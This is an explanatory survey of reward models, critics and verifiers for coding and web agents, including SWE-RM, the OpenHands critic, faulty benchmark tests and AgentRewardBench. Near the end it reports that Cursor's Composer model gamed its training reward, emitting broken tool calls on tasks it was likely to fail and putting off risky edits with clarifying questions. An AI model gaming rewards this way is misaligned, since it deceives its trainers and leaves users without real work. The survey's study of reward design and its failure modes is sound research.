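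Calibration error asks whether the scores work as probabilities. It sorts *n* runs into bins *B*₁ to *B*_M by score and compares each bin's average score with its actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average score}(B_m)\big|$$

The paper uses ten bins, but two are enough here, one for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest. P's scores average 0.8 in the upper bin, where every run succeeded, and 0.2 in the lower bin, where none did. The gap between average score and success rate is 0.2 in both bins, so the calibration error is 0.2. Q's scores also average 0.8 in the upper bin, but only one of the three runs there succeeded. They average 0.3 in the lower bin, where two of three succeeded. The gaps are 0.47 and 0.37, which average to a calibration error of 0.42.

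Shum and colleagues found the same pattern in the real models. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. They also plotted the scores of 32 runs on each of eight tasks. A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

### Which measure predicts training?

The experiment is good evidence that selection results are not enough to choose a reward model for reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about which other measure to use, because A and B differed in both AUC and calibration. They also differed in training data. A was trained on a mixture of agents and sources, with two successes for every failure, while B was trained on Claude's runs on a single source, with one success for every four failures.

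A reward model's calibration does not determine how well it trains an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs on every task, and a reward model gives every run a score of 0.4. The calibration error is zero, but all the runs in a group tie, so the agent learns nothing. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but would not change any GRPO advantages, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. An appendix to the paper argues that a calibrated reward gives the same expected update as the true results, but the first example contradicts this.

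The paper's AUC is also limited because it mostly compares runs of different tasks. Shum and colleagues computed it over 16,000 runs, 32 for each of 500 tasks, so at most one in 500 of the compared pairs comes from a single task. A model can therefore raise its AUC by telling easy tasks from hard ones, the shortcut described in the first section. Averaging per-task AUCs would be more informative. The plots for eight tasks are closer to this, and they probably explain the collapse better than either summary number.

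### What makes a better reward model

The ablations, in which Shum and colleagues changed one aspect of training at a time, are useful partly because they report all three measures.

The amount of training data had the clearest effect. Models trained on more than about 20,000 runs generally selected better as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes selected worse. A poorly trained model occasionally gives a very high score to a failed run of an unfamiliar kind, and one such score is enough to make it select that run. If each failed run has a 2% chance of receiving such a score, the chance that at least one does is 8% among 4 failed runs and 45% among 30. Cobbe and colleagues suggested the same cause for the decline in their mathematics experiments.

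Increasing the training data from 25,000 to 100,000 runs improved selection only a little, but it separated the scores of successes and failures more clearly. Calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training runs, about seven times as high as with 100,000. A developer who looked only at selection might therefore stop collecting data too early.

The ratio of successes to failures changed calibration much more than it changed selection.

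| Successes to failures in training | ECE, Flash runs | ECE, Max runs | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max | AUC, Flash runs | AUC, Max runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 0.805 | 0.755 |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 0.782 | 0.734 |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 0.789 | 0.736 |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 0.789 | 0.742 |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 0.778 | 0.738 |

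A likely reason is that each model's scores reflect the success rate in its training data. At a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training runs had succeeded, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds in 67% of its runs on the benchmark, so a model trained at that ratio will give scores that are too low. A developer could correct much of this afterwards by raising all the scores with a fixed formula that preserves their order and therefore the AUC. This explanation is incomplete, because calibration was slightly worse at 1:2 than at 1:4.

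The experiments on whose runs to train on broadly agree with SWE-Gym's. Training on a mixture of Claude's runs and runs by the agent being scored gave the best AUC for both agents, 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max. For Max, however, the mixture gave the lowest selection result, 70.2% compared with 71.0% for a model trained only on Max's own runs. The difference is four tasks, which is too small to support a preference either way.

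Of the data sources used alone, SWE-rebench, an automatically collected set of GitHub tasks, gave the best AUC and selection results. Adding two other sources did not change the selection results, which stayed at 61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max, but it slightly reduced calibration error, from 0.076 to 0.067 for Flash and from 0.048 to 0.033 for Max.

Input length mattered more than any of these choices except the amount of data. A limit of 32,000 tokens leaves most runs without a score, and the table shows how input length affects selection among Max's runs.

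| Input limit (tokens) | Runs it can score (%) | Best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| 32,000 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| 64,000 | 88.3 | 70.6 |
| 128,000 | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| 256,000 | 100 | 74.4 |

At the two shortest limits, the model does about as well as one unselected run (67.0%), as expected if it can score so few runs. The last increase in the limit is harder to explain, because it made only another 0.5% of runs scorable but raised the result by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Those very long runs may include rare successes on hard tasks, or the difference may be noise.

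### Selection on SWE-bench Verified

The finished model gave the following results in December 2025. Agentless is an earlier system that ranks patches with generated tests, and DeepSWE is a 2025 project that built both a test-based and a learned selector. AUC and calibration error were measured on Max's runs.

| Selector, with 32 runs per task | AUC | ECE | Flash (%) | Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
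| None (one run) | – | – | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless (tests) | – | – | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE (tests) | – | – | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym verifier (learned) | 0.752 | 0.283 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE (learned) | 0.740 | 0.139 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 62.0 | 74.6 |

The older selectors had helped the weaker agents of their time, but they did little to improve Max's results, and three of the four made them worse. SWE-RM improved Max's results by 7.6 points. It also had the best result on runs by OpenHands-LM-32B, reaching 48.8% compared with 44.6% for the next best selector. None of SWE-RM's training data came from that agent, so this is evidence that it transfers to new agents.

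The pooled figures in the AUC column are a poor guide to how well a verifier selects runs. The SWE-Gym verifier's AUC is only 0.016 below SWE-RM's, but its picks solve 9.2 points fewer tasks. Much of that gap may come from input length, since the SWE-Gym verifier is limited to 32,000 tokens and SWE-RM reached only 67.4% with that limit. Length is a weaker explanation for DeepSWE's learned selector, which accepts 76,000 tokens and still did worse than SWE-RM at 64,000.

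By February 2026, when OpenAI put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 80.9%, the agents that SWE-RM improved were well behind the leaders. It is an open question whether SWE-RM can still find the rarer and subtler failures of a stronger agent.

### SWE-RM as a reward

For the reinforcement learning experiments, Shum and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter agent that had already learned from example agent runs. It made 16 attempts at each training task, with up to 100 steps per attempt. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way but computes the probability ratio for a whole run instead of for each token.

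Shum and colleagues compared four rewards: tests alone, SWE-RM alone, both together, and a poorly calibrated reward model. With one run per task, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. The agent trained on SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but later fell behind the one trained on the combined reward. They attribute the later lag to errors in SWE-RM's scores that no test corrected.

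The order was similar on four other benchmarks: Terminal Bench, SWE-bench Live (which uses recent issues), and two that cover several programming languages.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
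| Badly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

As a training reward, SWE-RM alone was about as good as the tests alone. Combining the two added 1.5 to 2.5 points over tests alone. Each gain is small, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, but the combined reward came first on all five benchmarks. SWE-RM had no role in the evaluation, so these results show that the agent's skills transferred, but not how well SWE-RM would judge runs in other programming languages.

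The badly calibrated model hurt results far more than SWE-RM improved them, which shows that a poor reward model can be much worse than none. The result doesn't isolate calibration as the cause, because the model also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 runs, all by Claude and from one data source.

A later experiment supports the view that a good learned reward can nearly replace tests. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that judges a patch by searching the project's files for evidence, without running any code. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter agent with three rewards.

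| Reward in training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE's learned verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

An agent trained on rewards from Dockerless scored within 1.3 points of one trained on test results on every benchmark, while an agent trained on rewards from DeepSWE's verifier learned nothing useful. However, Dockerless compares each patch with a correct one, so it can supply rewards only for tasks that somebody has already solved, whereas SWE-RM needs only the agent's run.

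### Learning from four failed runs

The combined reward adds SWE-RM's score *s* to a number that depends on the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the tests fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent finishes four runs of a task and all of them fail.

| SWE-RM score | Reward from tests | Advantage from tests | Combined reward | Advantage from combined reward |
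|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.60 |

With tests alone, the four runs tie and the agent learns nothing from the task. Training on the combined reward makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the run that scored 0.6, and less likely to repeat the two lowest-scoring runs. This helps if the 0.6 run came closest to a correct repair, for example if it changed the right function but missed one case.

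SWE-RM was trained to predict whether the tests pass, though, not to recognise partial progress. AUC measures only how well it ranks successes above failures. A failed run can score 0.6 because it is nearly correct or because it only looks correct. Shum and colleagues do not measure how well SWE-RM ranks failures against each other, even though part of the combined reward's advantage depends on it.

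When some runs succeed, no failure gets a higher reward than a success, because *s* never exceeds 1. But a failure can receive a positive advantage. Suppose one run passes with a score of 0.1 and three fail with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the advantages are +1.17, +0.65, −0.39 and −1.43. Training would encourage the failed run that scored 0.9, whereas training with tests alone would discourage all three failures equally.

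*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem without a separately trained reward model. The agent's own language model compares how well the agent debugged in pairs of runs with the same test result. These comparisons determine a small bonus that cannot raise a failed run's reward above a successful run's. This improved two Qwen3 agents on two benchmarks. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead use a process reward model in *SWE-TRACE*, arguing that one result at the end of a long run gives too little information about which steps helped.

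### Faults in the tests

All of these results rely on tests, either as labels or as the final measure, and tests can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one.

OpenAI studied the first problem in 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue did not require. For instance, in one task, pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution fails if it gives the function another name.

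In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. One task describes a single fault in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults, so an agent that fixes only the described one will fail.

Tests also often accept wrong patches. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 92 of 584 patches that had passed were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the benchmark. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place.

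Stronger tests can again reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied to the behaviour of a particular solution. The figure of one in five therefore depends on whether the revised tests are correct. Automatically written tests have the same problem. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the best system's tests detected the original bug and its known fix on 59.29% of tasks. The tests detected the bug, accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones on only 9.21% of tasks.

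Another problem with SWE-bench Verified is that its solutions are public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Nobody has tested whether SWE-RM recognises correct patches from memory because its base model saw some of the fixes in training. If it does, its selection results overstate its ability on new tasks.

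OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

### How can a model improve on its own labels?

Combining SWE-RM with tests improves training, even though the labels used to train SWE-RM came from tests. Shum and colleagues suggest that, with enough varied data, the model learns a less noisy measure of correctness than the individual labels provide.

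This can happen when the errors are random. Suppose the tests give the wrong label 10% of the time, regardless of the patch. A run that succeeds with probability *p* then receives a positive label with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Runs with a 90% chance of success would be labelled successful 82% of the time, and runs with a 30% chance, 34% of the time. The errors change the probabilities but keep their order, so a model that predicts the labels well will also rank the runs well.

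Tests that require an unmentioned function name come fairly close to this case. The name is specific to one task, so the model can't learn a general rule from it and will tend to score a sound patch highly even when it fails the tests. In the combined reward, that high score partly offsets the incorrect test result, as with the failed run that scored 0.9.

Shum and colleagues also removed tasks on which no run succeeded, since the tests or the description were often at fault. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) supports this decision, as it found that faulty tasks were much more common among those an agent never solved. Filtering out faulty tasks with an automatic judge also improved reinforcement learning results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, without lowering those on SWE-bench Verified. Shum and colleagues' simpler filter also removes sound tasks that were merely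 too hard.

Weak tests are a different problem because their errors follow a pattern. They accept patches that look right but miss an unusual case, and a model trained on their labels learns that such patches succeed. It learns the same about runs that pass the tests by a shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. More data of the same kind would reinforce these errors. Test labels also leave out anything users care about that no test checks, which is one reason the OpenHands critic draws on outcomes from real use.

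A simpler explanation does not require SWE-RM to be more accurate than tests. Tests don't distinguish between two failed runs of a task, but SWE-RM can, using what it learned from 100,000 runs of other tasks. The benchmarks can't show which explanation is right because they also use tests, so an agent would get no credit for patches that were better than the tests could detect. Engineers could help by reviewing runs on which SWE-RM and the tests disagree, but the SWE-RM paper reports no such review.

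### Newer judges

By mid-2026, general language models had overtaken several older trained verifiers. Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds on 776 runs, half of them successful.

| Judge | AUC on SWE-bench Verified | AUC on Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.610 | 0.537 |
| R2E-Gym verifier | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.759 | 0.595 |
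| Kimi-K2.5, prompted | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |

The comparison did not include SWE-RM, and SWE-RM's published AUC can't be compared directly with the scores in the table because AUC depends heavily on which runs a study uses. The SWE-Gym verifier, for example, scored 0.610 in this comparison but between 0.718 and 0.776 in the SWE-RM paper. Every judge in the table did worse on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. GPT-5.4's score fell the most, so prompting a strong general model does not guarantee transfer either.

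Another approach is to train a judge to reason before it answers. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) did this with a 30-billion-parameter model, first using explanations written by GPT-5.5 and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the tests. On issues outside its training data, the model's accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Before training, it approved almost everything and recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. Afterwards it recognised 64% of them.

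The trained model was right on 78% of all the test runs, a clear improvement on the 66% that always answering YES would have scored. But on the tasks from R2E-Gym, it was right 62% of the time, and always answering YES would have scored 68%. All the runs came from one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the test doesn't measure transfer to other agents. Hu and Chong have not yet used the model as a reward, and the experiment with models A and B is a reason not to guess the result from its accuracy.

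## The OpenHands critic: learning from real users' outcomes

SWE-RM learned from runs labelled by tests, but much of the work developers give coding agents comes with no tests. A user asks for a change, looks at the result, asks for something else and, perhaps days later, accepts part of the code. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an outcome reward model, which they call a critic, on sessions like this from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent developed by a company of the same name. (They are not the team behind Plan-RewardBench.)

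The company's earlier critic was trained on unit test results. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, used it to choose among five attempts per task, which raised OpenHands' score from 60.6% to 66.4%. Wang expected such a critic to work on everyday coding too, given enough data. But OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reported that critics trained only on benchmark runs did poorly with real users.

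### Outcomes that stand in for success

The data covers 38,241 conversations, which Wang and colleagues split into about 152,000 segments. A segment starts with a user's message and ends when the agent declares it has finished. The average segment has 38,000 tokens, but more than a tenth exceed the critic's training limit of 64,000 and lose their beginning, which contains the user's request.

Users' own ratings would be an obvious label, but they are rare. In an earlier study of OpenHands, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, found that users rated only about 5% of interactions. Wang and colleagues used two other outcomes. One is whether the project merged the pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to its code. The other is code survival, the share of a segment's code that remains in the final merged version:

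$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment's commits that remain in the merged change}}{\text{all lines added or modified in those commits}}$$

A commit is a saved set of changes. Suppose an agent writes a login form, the user asks for a correction, and the agent replaces a third of the lines before the project merges the result.

| Segment | Lines written | Lines in the merged version | Merge label | Survival |
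|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the form | 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Agent makes the correction | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The merge label gives both segments full credit, but their survival values differ. The main version of the critic counts a segment as a success only if its survival is exactly 1.

Only 6% of segments have a merge label, and only 4% have a survival label. In the training set, less than 3% have a survival label (4,266 of 150,290). A segment gets a survival label only if the researchers can trace a commit to it, so the labeled segments are not a random sample. A user who gives up on the agent may never commit anything, so the labels probably leave out many of the worst failures.

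### Reading 24 features from the record

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features, which they call Critic Rubrics. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, nine describe the user's reply and two concern infrastructure. For example, "insufficient testing" means the agent skipped a reasonable check of a risky change, and "loop behaviour" means it repeated a failed action at least three times. "Scope creep" covers additions that nobody requested, such as an extra dashboard. A "removal or reversion request" is a reply asking the agent to undo its work.

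OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment. It received the run and the user's next message, if there was one, but not the outcome, and was told to mark a feature as present only on specific evidence. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was trained to reproduce these labels and takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3. Wang and colleagues measured how well the critic matches o3, but not how often o3's labels are correct.

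Leaving aside any weights on the terms, the training loss over *N* segments has the form

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[m_i\,\ell(\hat y_i, y_i) + \sum_k \ell(\hat f_{ik}, f_{ik})\Big]$$

Here ℓ is the classification loss from the first section, *y* is the outcome, and *f*ₖ records whether feature *k* is present. The switch *m* is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 otherwise, so a segment without one still trains the critic to recognise features.

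With about 4,000 outcomes attached to very long records, a model can easily fit incidental patterns, such as one agent's phrasing. The features train it to represent things like an unfinished repair in every segment. Predicting the outcome is then easier, because the model only has to weigh faults it can already recognise.

This helps only if the features are related to success. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was when o3 found the feature.

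| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Loop behaviour | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Scope creep | −2 | −5 | +4 |
| Removal or reversion request | – | – | −13 |

In Wang and colleagues' data from real use, six of the agent's thirteen faults have a statistically significant association with success, and four of the six associations are positive. These figures don't support their statement that the faults generally remain negatively associated with success. Taking risky actions without permission is one of the faults positively associated with success, perhaps because users who let an agent act without asking also review its code less closely and so keep more of it.

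### Choosing among eight runs

To test how well the critic selects among runs, Wang and colleagues used eight runs of each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted only the 148 tasks on which some runs passed the tests and others failed. A randomly picked run succeeded on 57.9% of these tasks, and the critic's pick succeeded on 73.8%.

Leaving out the other 352 tasks makes sense for measuring the critic's skill, because no selector can change the result when all eight runs succeed or all eight fail. But it makes the benefit look more than three times as large, since 15.9 points on the remaining tasks is only 4.7 points over all 500. An appendix gives a close figure of 4.6 points, with 77.8% for the critic and 73.2% for a random pick. A perfect selector would reach about 86%, so the critic achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.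 SWE-RM added 7.6 points for its strongest agent, with 32 runs per task. That figure also covers the whole benchmark, so it is comparable to the critic's 4.6 points, not 15.9.

Much of the gain depends on mixing two models' runs. The critic gained 14.8 points with four runs drawn from the mixture, but only 3.9 points with four runs by Sonnet alone (at most six tasks) and 2.6 points with four by Opus alone (at most four tasks). In a mixture, a critic can gain by recognising the stronger model's work, which doesn't help a developer who runs only one model. The experiment should have included a baseline that always picks an Opus run. That baseline would match the critic if Opus solved about nine points more of the benchmark than Sonnet.

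A critic trained on survival but not on the features gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs and lost 8.1 on Opus's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features help a critic transfer between agents. The evidence is thin, because a critic that was trained with the features and counted survival of one half or more as success also lost 1.2 points on Opus's runs.

### Stopping at the first good run

With early stopping, the agent retries a task until an attempt scores above 0.5, up to a limit of eight attempts. On the same 148 tasks, this gained 17.7 points over a random pick and took 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than eight.

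That saving is relative to picking one of eight runs at random, which is wasteful because a single run succeeds just as often. Early stopping takes 35% more attempts than a single run. It would also save less on tasks that the agent cannot solve, where a good critic rejects every attempt and the agent makes all eight.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the critic's ability to tell better attempts from worse ones. A critic trained only on SWE-Gym runs did worse than chance at choosing between two attempts, but early stopping with the same critic still gained 12.9 points, using 5.12 attempts on average. Wang and colleagues do not explain how early stopping gained so much with such an inaccurate critic.

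In the product, by contrast, users can turn on a mode that sends the agent back to work if its predicted chance of success is below 60% or the probability of any one fault is above 75%, according to OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*. The message names the fault, such as insufficient testing, and the agent gets up to three rounds by default. A single score like SWE-RM's could not identify the fault. None of the paper's experiments tests this loop, and fixed thresholds need well-calibrated scores, which the paper does not measure. Advice given during a run has better evidence. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to guide an agent every few steps and improved six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 points on SWE-bench Verified.

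### Choosing training data

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. They fine-tuned it on three sets of 3,673 real segments. The model solved 46.2% after training on a random set, 47.8% after training on the segments that the critic scored highest, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived in full.

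The critic's advantage over random selection is eight tasks out of 500, which is too small to be sure of. The survival labels had a larger advantage of 21 tasks, but they are available for only a few percent of segments, while the critic can score every segment.

### From benchmark to real use, and back

The paper's comparison of critics is a rare test of transfer between benchmarks and real work. The table shows each critic's AUC and the result of using it to pick from eight runs on the 148 tasks. For real use, AUC measures how well each critic predicts the outcome it was trained to predict.

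| What the critic learned from | AUC, real use | AUC, SWE-bench | Best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 0.59 | 45.6 |
| Adding real runs: merge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57.1 |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 0.64 | 72.1 |
| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 63.6 |
| Full survival and features | 0.69 | 0.62 | 73.8 |
| At least half surviving, and features | 0.54 | 0.66 | 72.1 |
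| Survival as a fraction, and features | 0.51 | 0.62 | 45.6 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9 |

The critic trained only on SWE-Gym did no better than chance on real outcomes. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that passing tests is misaligned with success in real use. But the same critic did worse than random selection on SWE-bench, so it was weak even on benchmark runs. It was trained on only 4,238 runs, and Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes made worse selections as candidates were added. A benchmark critic as well trained as SWE-RM might transfer better to real use.

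Adding real runs and features to the training data raised the best-of-8 result from 45.6% to 73.8%. This is not a pure test of transfer from real use to a benchmark, because every critic in the table also trained on the SWE-Gym runs. The fine-tuning experiment is a cleaner test because its three training sets contained only real segments. The set chosen by real outcomes produced the agent that passed the most tests.

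Predicting real outcomes remained hard. Code survived in 60% of the segments that the best critic accepted, compared with 54% of all segments. The features improved real-use AUC in only one of the four versions that used them. Wang and colleagues argue that survival is a better label than merging, citing AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58, but without the features the AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64.

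### Is kept code correct code?

A reviewer may reject sound work or accept faulty work, so neither outcome measures correctness. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written patches. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejections were for poor style, which matters to a project but which tests do not measure. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged, so merging is a noisy label even for good work.

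As with faulty tests, random errors like these do less harm than faults that reviewers regularly miss, because the critic learns to count those faults as successes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that, in most cases, the tests merged with the fix also pass on the unfixed code. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that code written by agents in real sessions introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by people.

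Wang and colleagues measure code survival at the merge, so it cannot reflect problems that appear later. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects after the merge. Developers changed agents' code about as often as human code, but the rate of corrective changes was 46% higher for agents' code. The size of this difference is uncertain. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reran the design on other data and found that the result depends on how researchers classify the purpose of each change.

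User satisfaction is no better a measure of correctness. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of seven kinds of task. The users may have valued qualities that the benchmarks don't measure, or missed errors that tests would have caught.

Even so, an agent fine-tuned on surviving code passed more tests, which suggests that survival is related to correctness. Survival is therefore a reasonable label where no tests exist. It is riskier as a reward, because reinforcement learning rewards an agent for exploiting any gap between the label and good work. Wang and colleagues propose using their critic as a reward but do not try it.

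The coding tool Cursor already trains its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often than the previous version's and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to game the reward. At first, the training system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers had to change the reward both times. The survival label has a similar gap. A segment with no commit gets no label, so a critic trained on these labels has little evidence about how to score an agent that avoids the work.

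## AgentRewardBench: when judges, success checks and experts disagree

The OpenHands critic learned from the code that users kept. Most other studies treat a programmed success check as the truth, although faulty unit tests show that such checks can be wrong. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, uses a third standard, expert judgment. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) on tasks from five test suites. AgentRewardBench compares their answers with those of the suites' own checks and 12 prompted judges.

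For each run, an expert answered whether the agent had completed the task, whether it had caused unintended side effects and whether it had repeated actions unnecessarily, with "unsure" allowed as an answer. Expert labels contain mistakes. If 5% of them were wrong, a flawless judge would agree with them only 95% of the time, so differences of a few points between good judges mean little. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that its verifier agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, which is close to the best result that can be measured with human labels.

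### What a web success check compares

WebArena, one of the five suites, has 812 tasks on private copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent tested on these tasks, lists three kinds of check. An address check compares the address of the page where the agent stopped with the expected one. A page-content check looks for a required item on the final page, such as a new forum post. An answer check compares the agent's reply with the right answer. WebArena originally did this by searching the reply for matching text. Surfer 2's evaluation instead had five GPT-4.1 judges vote on the reply, so even an official check can include a prompted judge.

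These rules cover only the outcomes their programmer foresaw. An agent can fail a check by giving the right answer in an unexpected format, or by making the right change and then making an unnecessary click. A check can also pass a failed run. For example, a search for the text "12" would accept the answer "120".

### Checks miss successes, and judges accept failures

The table compares the checks with a GPT-4o judge that received a text version of the page. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reprints the benchmark's main results. The success counts and the judge's recall are calculated from the percentages in that paper.

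| Suite | Successes according to experts | Check: precision | Check: recall | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 119 | 79.0 | 53.8 | 70.2 | 89.1 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 79 | 85.2 | 58.2 | 63.0 | 86.1 |
| WorkArena (office tasks) | 37 | 100 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| WorkArena++ (harder office tasks) | 52 | 83.3 | 38.5 | 63.0 | 55.8 |
| AssistantBench (finding information) | 8 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
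| All | 295 | 83.8 | 55.9 | 69.8 | 83.1 |

The checks accepted 165 of the 295 successful runs and 32 failed ones. GPT-4o accepted 245 successful runs but also 106 failed ones. No judge was best on every suite. The quality of the checks varied even more across suites, from nearly perfect on WorkArena to almost useless on AssistantBench, although AssistantBench had only eight successes, too few to measure this well.

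These errors matter for any study that uses a check as its standard. A judge that agreed with the experts on every WebArena run would accept 119 runs, but the check passes only 64 of them, so a researcher who trusted the check would report the judge's precision as 54%. The check also rejected 229 WebArena runs, of which the experts judged 55 (24%) successful, and a reward model trained on the check's labels would learn to give those 55 runs low scores.

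### Two runs that were scored wrongly

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, describes a run that shows how a check can miss a success. An agent based on GPT-5.5 had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It worked out the answer, about 3 hours and 24 minutes, within four steps, then wrote several closing commands in an invalid format. It eventually stopped correctly, but the evaluation still recorded an error. A developer who needs agents to follow a strict output format might agree with that result, but the agent had done the research the user asked for.

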